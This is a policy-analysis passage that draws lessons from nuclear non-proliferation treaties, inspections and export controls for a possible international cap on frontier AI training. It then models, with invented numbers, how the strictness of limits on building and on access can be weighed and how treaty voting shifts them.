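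At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both comprehensive inspections and the Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had the inspections without the protocol, and four had neither. Brazil had not signed the protocol by May 2024, according to a table in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership* (2021). The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) does not list Argentina, and Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought the protocol into force.

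A working paper for the 2026 conference, posted on the website of Japan's Foreign Ministry, argues that inspectors can fully achieve the aims of Article III only with both instruments. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) insists that nobody should turn "voluntary confidence-building measures" into legal duties. The protocol is the obvious candidate, though the paper does not name it. The paper adds that extra measures must not weaken the rights of states that have already renounced nuclear weapons, and that efforts to stop the spread of these weapons must go along with disarmament.

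In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. This may be sincere bargaining, since consent to inspection is one of the few things a non-nuclear state can withhold. Refusing also lets Brazil protect the design of its centrifuges.

Nearly three quarters of these states accepted the stricter inspections, which is encouraging for verifying a cap on AI training. But many of the 137 that accepted have almost nothing to inspect, while Brazil and Argentina, which have not accepted, both have enrichment technology. Kenya might likewise admit AI inspectors readily, while India or Saudi Arabia, which have far more chips, might not.

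### The prohibition treaty of 2017

By 2017 many non-nuclear states had given up on Article VI producing a limit, so they wrote their own. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans its members from making, testing, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and its preamble restates the right to peaceful nuclear energy. On paper, it is the closest that states without a technology have come to combining a total limit on building with unrestricted civilian access.

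The inspection rules in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons are surprisingly mild. According to the Ban Monitor, non-nuclear members must have comprehensive inspections, but they need the Additional Protocol only if they already had it when the treaty took effect in January 2021.

By November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, so the treaty doesn't restrict any state that has nuclear weapons. All nine are spending heavily on their arsenals. The treaty's supporters hope that it will make the weapons less respectable and increase the pressure to disarm. Joining required little change from most members, since they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

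All 54 African states support the prohibition treaty, while 33 of Europe's 47 states oppose it. For AI, the pattern has so far been almost the reverse, as the few requests for limits on building it have come mainly from Europe. Finland and Norway, which want control of frontier models, have not joined the prohibition treaty.

Alliances explain much of the difference. The Ban Monitor counts 33 "umbrella" states, which have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's for protection, and 29 of them are in Europe. These governments believe they benefit from the weapons and do not want to outlaw them. Frontier AI does not yet protect Finland in the same way. If European armies came to depend on American models, European support for a cap might weaken.

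African states' record on nuclear treaties also makes their silence on frontier training less informative. The prohibition treaty came 47 years after the NPT took effect, and followed years of campaigning and three large conferences on what a nuclear explosion does to people. Frontier AI is a much newer subject at the United Nations.

### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT normally review it every five years. Their latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted that the final document criticize Iran. The draft declared that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected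 nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute also caused each of the deadlocks in 2015 and 2022. The first was over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and the second was over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. A dispute over Iran is poor evidence of what non-nuclear states want in general.

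The United States and China criticised each other's arsenals in public, but Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers worked together during the drafting to remove specific commitments to disarm. By the fourth revision, the text no longer criticised growing arsenals or mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or a halt in producing material for bombs. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

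The majority did stop the United States from deleting a passage that supported the treaty banning nuclear test explosions. This protected an existing commitment, but the majority couldn't obtain a new one from the states it would restrict.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers afterwards that disarmament and non-proliferation were "two sides of the same coin", and that they could not count on one without the other. *A Broken Bargain*, an analysis by the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked duties as separate. An AI agreement that traded a cap for technology could fail in the same way if each side enforced only the half it liked.

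### Non-nuclear states that restrict exports and themselves

Many states without the bomb do not want freer access to nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, consists of 48 governments that agree on rules for nuclear exports. All but five are non-nuclear-weapon states, including Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Mexico and South Africa.

Mexico, South Africa, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand belong to both the suppliers' group and the prohibition treaty, so they want nobody to build the weapons and also help control the technology. South Africa is also in the Non-Aligned Movement, which complains about export control regimes like the suppliers' group. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are among eleven non-nuclear states that presented the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), which covers export controls, inspections and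 peaceful cooperation together.

Governments join a suppliers' group for practical reasons, since some have nuclear goods to sell and all get a say in the rules. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its guidelines on enrichment in 2011, it made the Additional Protocol a condition of sale but temporarily accepted a regional inspection system instead. Brazil and Argentina, which run such a system, could have blocked a rule that shut them out because the Group decides by consensus. A country such as Malaysia might similarly prefer joining a future chip suppliers' group to campaigning against it.

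Other non-nuclear states have limited themselves. The NPT leaves groups of countries free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions, as Latin America had already agreed to do in 1967. The South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia followed. Each member gives up the bomb partly to be sure that its neighbours do the same. The Movement also wants the five nuclear powers to promise unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons against states in these zones.

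These zones are evidence that states without a technology will accept limits on themselves as well as on others. They also suggest a way for such states to bargain over AI. A group of African governments could ban training above some cap on their territory in return for a guarantee from Washington that it would not cut off their access to hosted models. Malawi would give up nothing at present by agreeing to this. India would give up more, so its signature would be stronger evidence that it accepts limits on itself.

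### Fuhrmann on civilian help and the bomb

If help with reactors makes nuclear weapons more likely, Article IV undermines Article II, and free access is hard to combine with a firm limit on building. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether it does, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. The study compared countries over time to see whether those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or get a bomb, after allowing for other influences such as wealth and military threats.

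Fuhrmann found that both outcomes became more likely, especially for countries that faced security threats. Even apparently "innocuous" help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, had an effect. In the best-known case, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test using a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes.

Civilian agreements may be a sign of a government's ambition to build a bomb rather than the source of it, because a government that secretly wants one has good reason to sign such agreements first. Suppliers' choices also make the cause harder to identify. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann used the same kind of data to study why countries give nuclear help, and found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided them. Political relationships mattered more. If suppliers favoured friends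 with dangerous neighbours, those friends would have had more agreements and also more reason to want a bomb. Statistical controls for military threats reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's study in *Correspondence* (2010), published in the same journal. In separate research, Kroenig attributes the danger of proliferation mainly to sensitive help, such as enrichment technology or weapon designs. On that view, suppliers can sell reactors fairly safely if they don't sell centrifuges.

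Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Miller argues that an energy programme gives a country more technical ability, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann counted agreements, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

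A real effect could still be small in absolute terms. To take invented numbers, suppose a country has a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and civilian help doubles it to 0.4%. The chance of an attempt over 50 years then rises from about 10% to about 18%, so about four in five countries that got the help would still not try in that time. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and around two dozen of them have no nuclear weapons.

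On this record, access to civilian nuclear technology makes building weapons easier, but inspections and a refusal to sell the most sensitive equipment have mostly kept access from leading to weapons. Fuhrmann's finding about training scientists is the most worrying for AI. An engineer who learns to fine-tune a model for a Kenyan hospital learns skills that a frontier developer needs, but cannot train a frontier model without a large cluster.

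### What carries over to AI

Belfield's proposed chip agreement borrows openly from the NPT, but some analysts think the comparison is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes three objections. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Second, AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its abilities improve.

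The first objection strengthens the demand for access. A country without reactors can burn gas or build dams, but it may have no good substitute for AI in dozens of industries. Poorer states would therefore lose more from an AI treaty that restricted civilian technology than they lost from nuclear export controls.

The second is only partly right. AI Frontiers accepts that chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, but points to smuggling, better algorithms and China's progress in making its own chips. Chips soon go out of date, though, whereas enriched uranium lasts for millions of years, so cutting off the supply takes effect faster for chips.

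Gradual progress in AI makes it harder to decide where to set a limit. Any threshold for a frontier model is a judgement, whereas nuclear weapons can be defined without choosing a minimum explosive yield. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might one day give its first owner a lasting, all-or-nothing advantage, and the case for a nuclear-style limit on building AI is strongest if that happens.

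A more serious difference is that models can be copied. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if that much disappears, an inspector can find the gap by weighing what is left. A model with a trillion weights fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't determine how many copies of a model exist by taking inventory.

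Only governments sign the NPT, and no company owns a nuclear weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models, which changes who has to agree, and a treaty would bind them only through American law. There is a nuclear precedent for this, because private firms sell reactors under government licence. But other governments can also bargain with AI developers directly, as the European Commission did over Mythos, at least until the US government overrides the arrangement.

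Disarmament also differs from a cap on AI because it requires leading states to destroy weapons they already rely on, whereas a cap would mostly stop companies from building something that doesn't exist yet. Latin American states found it easier to renounce the bomb before any of them had it, and an early cap on AI might be easier to agree on for the same reason.

States without frontier developers could also learn from a concession that non-nuclear states made in 1995. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to continue it. They extended it indefinitely, as part of a package that included promises on disarmament and the Middle East. The Non-Aligned Movement still complains that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises, but its members can no longer refuse to renew the treaty. An AI treaty with a fixed term would let governments check whether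 the leading developers had stayed under the cap before agreeing to renew the treaty.

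## Whether stringency is a single quantity

Before renewing an AI treaty, its members would want to know whether its limits had become stricter or looser since they signed. They might find that the limit on building AI had tightened while the limits on access had loosened. Bringing more states into the talks can also move the two kinds of limit in opposite directions. When that happens, people can say whether the limits are stricter overall only if they have agreed how much of one is worth how much of the other. They don't need such an agreement when both move in the same direction.

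### Two numbers instead of one

Suppose we describe each regime, meaning a whole set of limits, by two numbers from 0 to 1. The first is how strictly it limits building and the second is how strictly it limits access, with 0 for no limit and 1 for a total ban. Take two invented regimes:

- Regime A: (0.8, 0.3)
- Regime B: (0.4, 0.7)

A is stricter on building and B is stricter on access. A third regime at (0.9, 0.8) would be stricter than either of them on both counts, and nobody would have to weigh anything to see that. To rank A against B, we need a weight w for building:

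Stringency = w × building + (1 − w) × access

A then scores 0.3 + 0.5w and B scores 0.7 − 0.3w. Both score 0.55 at w = 0.5. A is stricter if building gets more than half the weight, and B if it gets less.

The ranking also depends on the scores, and a treaty's text doesn't determine whether a cap of 10^26 FLOP should score 0.4 or 0.7. A second scorer might agree that A has the tighter limit on building but think the gap is small, and rate the two limits at 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 0.8 and 0.4. Building would then need more than two thirds of the weight for A to score higher overall.

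### How existing indices choose their weights

People who compile indices of regulation routinely have to choose how much weight to give each power. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of laws against misinformation, gives a government 5 points for the power to imprison people, 3 for fines, 2 for removing content and 1 for requiring corrections. A government that can only imprison people scores 5, and one that can only order removals and corrections scores 3. If each power counts equally, the second government scores higher, by 2 to 1. The paper's findings about whole regions held up in a check with equal weights, but it warns that other weights may still change the scores of individual countries.

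*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) likewise depends on choices about how to weight different measures and put them on a common scale. It also relies on public evidence, so a government that publishes little is harder to score.

Environmental economists have the same difficulty. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, identify four conceptual obstacles: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage. They find that few approaches come close to the ideal of a single, practical measure based on theory.

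Multidimensionality is the problem with A and B, and the other three obstacles also have equivalents in AI. Simultaneity means that rules and AI progress affect each other. A government may tighten its rules because its developers are advancing quickly, so strict rules and fast progress would appear together and the rules would look useless. Industrial composition matters because a ban on frontier training would stop no projects in Malawi but several in the United States. Capital vintage, the age of equipment, matters because old factories often face different rules from new ones. A cap on new training could similarly leave stronger models from before the cap in use.

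One alternative is to report each category separately instead of combining them into a total. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare seven countries and the European Union, scoring each criterion against the legal provision that supports the judgement. They keep the differences between categories visible because a statute and a detailed voluntary guideline can address the same problem while creating different duties. Their framework covers governments' written rules and guidelines and does not estimate enforcement. A table of AI red lines built the same way would list the cap on training and the rules on chip exports in separate columns and leave readers to weigh them.

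### Expected harm as a common scale

There is a more principled way to choose the weights. Governments limit AI in order to prevent harm, so we could call a regime stricter if it leaves less harm behind. Imagine that AI would cause 10 units of harm without any limits, some of it through what developers build and the rest through who gets hold of it. Suppose also that each limit removes its own fraction of its own kind of harm. A removes 80% of the harm from building and 30% of the harm from access. If the split is 6 and 4, then

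- A leaves 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.0
- B leaves 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.8

so A is stricter. The ranking depends on the split:

| Harm from building | Harm from access | A leaves | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

The ranking again changes at one half, because the shares of harm serve as the weights. This is still an improvement, since the share of harm that comes from building is a fact about the world, even if nobody knows it yet, while a weight may be a matter of taste.

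The best survey evidence does not come close to settling this question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing those of others. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to one and a 21.0% chance that people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks would.

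If we use the figure for dangerous capabilities as a crude stand-in for harm from building, and the figure for weapons and cyberattacks as one for harm from access, building accounts for 51% of the total. Regime A then leaves 4.47 units of harm and regime B leaves 4.52, which is practically a tie. The 95% intervals are 16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1 to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. Combining opposite ends of the two intervals puts building's share anywhere from 38 to 64%, so either regime could leave less harm.

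Even this calculation makes the data look better than they are. The two categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The experts estimated how likely a catastrophe was, but one catastrophe may be a thousand times worse than another. Saeri and colleagues also report that the experts "diverge sharply" over how probable catastrophic outcomes are, and an average hides that disagreement.

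More evidence might narrow the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covered podcast guests, not governments, but if ministers disagree for similar reasons, incidents and experiments could bring their estimates of the split closer together.

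A harm scale would still leave out part of what people mean by "strict". A ban on selling chips to Luxembourg would be very strict for Luxembourg but prevent almost no harm. If we measure a rule's strictness by the burden on those it affects, A is stricter for OpenAI and B is stricter for a Kenyan company that wants to buy chips. The harm scale instead ranks regimes by how much safer they make the world, which a government may care about more. Governments also count different harms and benefits, as in the earlier payoff example, where two states ranked the same four outcomes in opposite orders.

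### When free access weakens the limit on building

So far each limit has worked independently of the other. If chips and weights spread freely, however, more people can break a cap on training. We can add this to the model with a number k between 0 and 1:

Effective limit on building = building × (1 − k × (1 − access))

At k = 0, access has no effect on the limit on building, and at k = 1, completely free access cancels it. With k = 0.5, A's limit on building falls from 0.8 to 0.52, while B's falls only from 0.4 to 0.34, because B restricts access more. Under the 6 and 4 split, A now leaves 5.68 units of harm and B leaves 5.16, so B has become the stricter regime, although neither text has changed and most of the harm still comes from building.

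The ranking of A and B changes at a k of about 0.3. The right value of k depends on the kind of access, since hosted access hardly weakens a cap, while uninspected training clusters could make it ineffective. Two governments might therefore agree on where harm comes from but still rank A and B differently because only one trusts inspectors.

Other interactions are harder to put into a formula. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition can weaken safeguards and that dependence on AI can leave people with fewer ways to intervene. Some harm therefore has several causes and cannot be attributed wholly to building or to access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI with human goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so when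 the user is a terrorist. A limit on building that required better alignment might thus increase the harm from access, although they think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this.

Even a single limit may not stay equally strict for long. Better training methods let developers do more under a fixed cap on computation, and such improvements can come suddenly. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about 7.2.

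### What happens when more states join

Imagine a treaty among three states that all want (0.3, 0.8), a loose limit on building and a strict one on access. Four states that want (0.8, 0.3) then join, and the seven vote on each limit separately by simple majority. In such a vote, the median position wins, because more than half of the voters would oppose any move away from it in either direction. With seven states, the median is the fourth position in order:

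- Building: 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, **0.8**, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8
- Access: 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, **0.3**, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8

Broader participation moves the treaty from (0.3, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.3), which makes the limit on building much stricter and the limit on access much looser. An index that weights the two limits equally would stay at 0.55.

The direction depends on who joins. The table keeps the original three members and varies the four newcomers, with invented positions.

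| What the four newcomers want | New median | Effect of broader participation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3): strict on building, free access | (0.8, 0.3) | Stricter on building, looser on access |
| (0.2, 0.7): like a large buyer of chips | (0.2, 0.7) | Looser on both |
| (0.9, 0.9): afraid of both dangers | (0.9, 0.9) | Stricter on both |

In each of the last two rows, the answer is the same whatever weights one uses. The newcomers get exactly what they want in every row because they are a majority and agree with one another. If only two of them joined, the original three would outvote them and neither limit would change.

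### Why votes on packages can go in circles

A draft resolution usually combines several limits, and governments accept or reject the whole text. Suppose three blocs have equal numbers of votes. A cautious bloc wants (0.8, 0.3), a security bloc wants (0.3, 0.8), and a growth bloc wants few limits of any kind, at (0.2, 0.2). Each bloc prefers the package closest to its own position. The table gives the distances for three packages.

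| Package | Cautious bloc | Security bloc | Growth bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (0.6, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Y (0.5, 0.6) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Z (0.2, 0.4) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

X beats Y with the votes of the cautious and growth blocs, Y beats Z with those of the cautious and security blocs, and Z beats X with those of the security and growth blocs. So for every package there is another that a majority prefers. If the chair holds two votes and the winner of the first faces the remaining package, the package that enters last always wins. The outcome then reflects the order of the votes, not the level of strictness that the three blocs want.

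McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when voters decide on more than one dimension, such cycles generally include nearly every possible outcome, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any package to almost any other. In theory, a clever chair could take the three blocs from a total ban to no limits at all, though in practice steering a vote towards the middle is much easier than steering it away.

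Real legislatures are more stable than this. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, attribute the stability to rules that restrict which proposals can compete with each other. One such rule is to vote on one limit at a time. Our three blocs would then settle at the median on each limit, (0.3, 0.3). The cautious and security blocs both prefer package Y to that result, but the rule prevents them from voting for it.

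Which issues are put to a vote matters as much as which voting rule is used. Suppose that the chair, hoping to be neutral, first asks how strict the limits should be in total, and then how far the limit on building should exceed the limit on access. The blocs want totals of 1.1, 1.1 and 0.4, so the median is 1.1. They want differences of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so the median is 0. The result is (0.55, 0.55), which makes both limits much stricter than the (0.3, 0.3) that the same blocs would choose by voting on building and access separately. Voting on total stringency can therefore change how strict the limits are. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, show that redefining the issues in this way can leave voters better off overall.

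In all these votes, each bloc's view of one limit is assumed not to depend on the other limit. If free access weakens a cap, the cautious bloc might want tighter limits on access once it had won a strict cap, and it would matter which limit came first on the agenda.

### Why treaties follow neither rule

A state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign it. In the example with seven states, the original three already have the limits they want, so any change makes them worse off. If the frontier developers are in those three states and the four newcomers insist on (0.8, 0.3), the three can refuse to sign. The newcomers would then have a strict limit on building that bound no frontier developer. To get the three to accept any change, the newcomers would have to offer something outside the two limits, such as money, market access or help with inspections.

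Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, starts from this need for consent. Gilligan argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a treaty with more members has to demand less of each only if all must adopt an identical policy. If eleven states are ranked by how much pollution they would accept, from least to most, and choose a single level by majority vote, they settle on the sixth state's preference. The first five on their own would settle on the third's, so adding the more reluctant states weakens the rule for everyone.

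If members can have different levels, the trade-off disappears from Gilligan's model. In a numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four leaves the fifth at 2 and lowers the total to about 3.5. A treaty among all five lets the fifth emit 1.34, and the total falls to about 2.2. Three of the original four also emit less than under the smaller treaty, 0.11 each instead of 0.33, because they now get something in return from the worst polluter. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on climate both let emissions differ between countries. The euro, by contrast, needs a single monetary policy, and European governments argued about whether a smaller group should go first.

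MIRI's draft sets the same ceiling on training for every country, so Gilligan would expect a trade-off. A reluctant government might demand a higher ceiling for all as a condition of joining. Setting different ceilings for different countries would avoid this, but it would probably work worse for AI than for pollution. A partial cut in pollution always helps a little. But if India's ceiling on training were ten times the American one, developers would move their training to India, and its ceiling would become the effective limit for everyone.

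Other duties can vary between members more safely than the ceiling can. A treaty could keep one ceiling while giving poorer members cheaper technology, fewer inspections where there are few chips, and more time to pass laws. Kenya and Malawi are far below any likely ceiling, so they would have little reason to ask for a higher one. The trade-off would mainly concern countries with large clusters or plans for their own frontier models.

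Gilligan's result depends on the model's requirement that every invited state accept before the treaty takes effect, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation. Without that requirement, the fifth state in the example would do better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. A Gulf state that stayed out of an AI treaty could do even better than a free rider by becoming a haven.

Other research finds the trade-off in particular settings. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it arises when a group of states first makes a trade agreement, because large groups disagree more, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models climate treaties and finds a choice between narrow, deep agreements that last longer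 and broad, shallow ones that soon end. A treaty on frontier AI would be a first agreement, so its drafters should probably expect some trade-off at the start.

More members can also make a limit more effective without changing its level. If a ceiling covers countries with 60% of the world's large clusters and new members raise that to 90%, there are far fewer places to evade it, even though the text of the limit is the same.

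### When one number is good enough

If one regime is stricter on both limits, any sensible index will rank it first. Otherwise, people need to agree on weights, though rough agreement may be enough. If every member of a treaty accepts that limits on building deserve between 60 and 80% of the weight, they can all call A stricter than B without agreeing on an exact figure. They could also agree on a model of harm, including how far free access weakens a cap, and derive the weights from it. The model would need regular revision, because the share of harm from each source will change as AI does.

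A single number also works tolerably well when the things it combines rise and fall together. One example is the environmental policy index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* describes the index as a simplification of a multidimensional reality, but reports that it correlates fairly strongly with surveys of how strict people think the rules are and with measures based on environmental outcomes. If countries that are strict about one kind of pollution tend to be strict about others, an average loses little information.

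For AI, averaging limits on building with limits on access would lose the most information in the cases that matter here. If Norway wants a strict cap on building and easy access while Washington wants the reverse, the two could have similar averages despite disagreeing about both limits. An index might still work for comparing governments that mostly want more of both limits with governments that want less of both.

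The question "Would broader participation make AI limits stricter?" is under-specified rather than meaningless, because more detail would give it an answer. "Is Bolivia bigger than Bangladesh?" is similar. Bolivia has more than seven times the land and Bangladesh has more than ten times the people, so the answer depends on which is meant. For AI limits, we need to know which limit the speaker means, which states would join, and whether they would decide by majority vote or by consent. Negotiators could try to answer, for example, whether a treaty that requires every member's consent would lower its ceiling on training if Australia, Finland and Norway joined. They could ask separately what would happen to chip exports.
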